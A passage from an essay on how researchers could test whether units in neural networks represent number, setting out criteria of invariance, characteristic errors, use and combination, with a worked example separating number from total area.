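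One can reject number adaptation and still accept the number sense, because other evidence for the number sense does not depend on adaptation. Sam Clarke, one of the critics of number adaptation, had cited it in defence of the number sense in his 2021 paper with Beck. The dispute shows how an accepted sign of number coding can acquire a serious rival explanation even after many successful controls. Researchers who study networks similarly accept tuning curves and Weber's law as signs of number coding, but far fewer kinds of experiment support them.

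### What each criterion demands of a unit

If controls alone cannot show what a unit encodes, researchers can look for several kinds of evidence that are unlikely to share a confound. The table lists four candidates.

| Criterion | What the unit must do | What could meet it without number |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Respond almost equally to the same number when size, spacing, contrast and kind of object change | A statistic that nobody varied |
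| Characteristic errors | Err as a system that registers separate items would, for example by treating joined dots as fewer | A response to the ends of lines |
| Use | Affect the network's answers about number when the experimenter changes its response | Total area, if it changed along with number |
| Combination | Contribute to correct comparisons and sums of different numbers | A magnitude that also adds, such as total area |

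A reasonable criterion for invariance would require number to have a much larger effect than any other magnitude across a wide range of images, and researchers would specify in advance how much larger. Requiring other magnitudes to have no effect would be too strict. Dot size or spacing influenced most of the adults whom Testolin and colleagues tested, so that rule would imply that most people do not represent number.

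Errors are useful only if rival explanations predict different errors. Errors that follow Weber's law don't meet this condition, since smell alone could have produced them in the elephants. Joining dots with bars is more informative because it adds area and edge length but reduces the number of objects. A unit that tracks area or total perimeter should respond as if there were more dots, while one that tracks the number of objects should respond as if there were fewer.

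The criterion of use is met if the rest of the network uses the unit's response as information about number. Removing a unit can show that the network depends on it, but not what the network uses it for. An object-recognition network might distinguish a bunch of grapes from a plum using a unit that responds to many small items, and texture would work as well as number for this. The experimenter therefore has to change the unit's response in a task where number and texture lead to different answers.

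Testing whether a system can combine quantities comes closest to testing for a concept of number. Clarke and Beck cite experiments in which people compare, add, subtract, multiply and divide quantities that they perceive only approximately. No single unit could do all this, so this test applies to the network that uses the unit's response.

Suppose a network is shown an image of four dots with an area of 800 each, then an image of eight dots with an area of 200 each, and must classify their combined number as more or fewer than the fourteen dots, also with an area of 200 each, in a third image. The correct answer is "fewer", because twelve is less than fourteen. A network that added total areas would answer "more", because 4,800 is greater than 2,800. A network would also answer incorrectly if it added perimeters, or if it added the Fourier power of the first two images and compared the sum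 with the power of the third.

The experimenter would need many such problems, with combinations of numbers that the network had not seen in training, because a network could memorise the answers to a few. Kondapaneni and Perona's network met a small part of this requirement. It could detect when a scene gained or lost one object, but only when the scene contained few objects.
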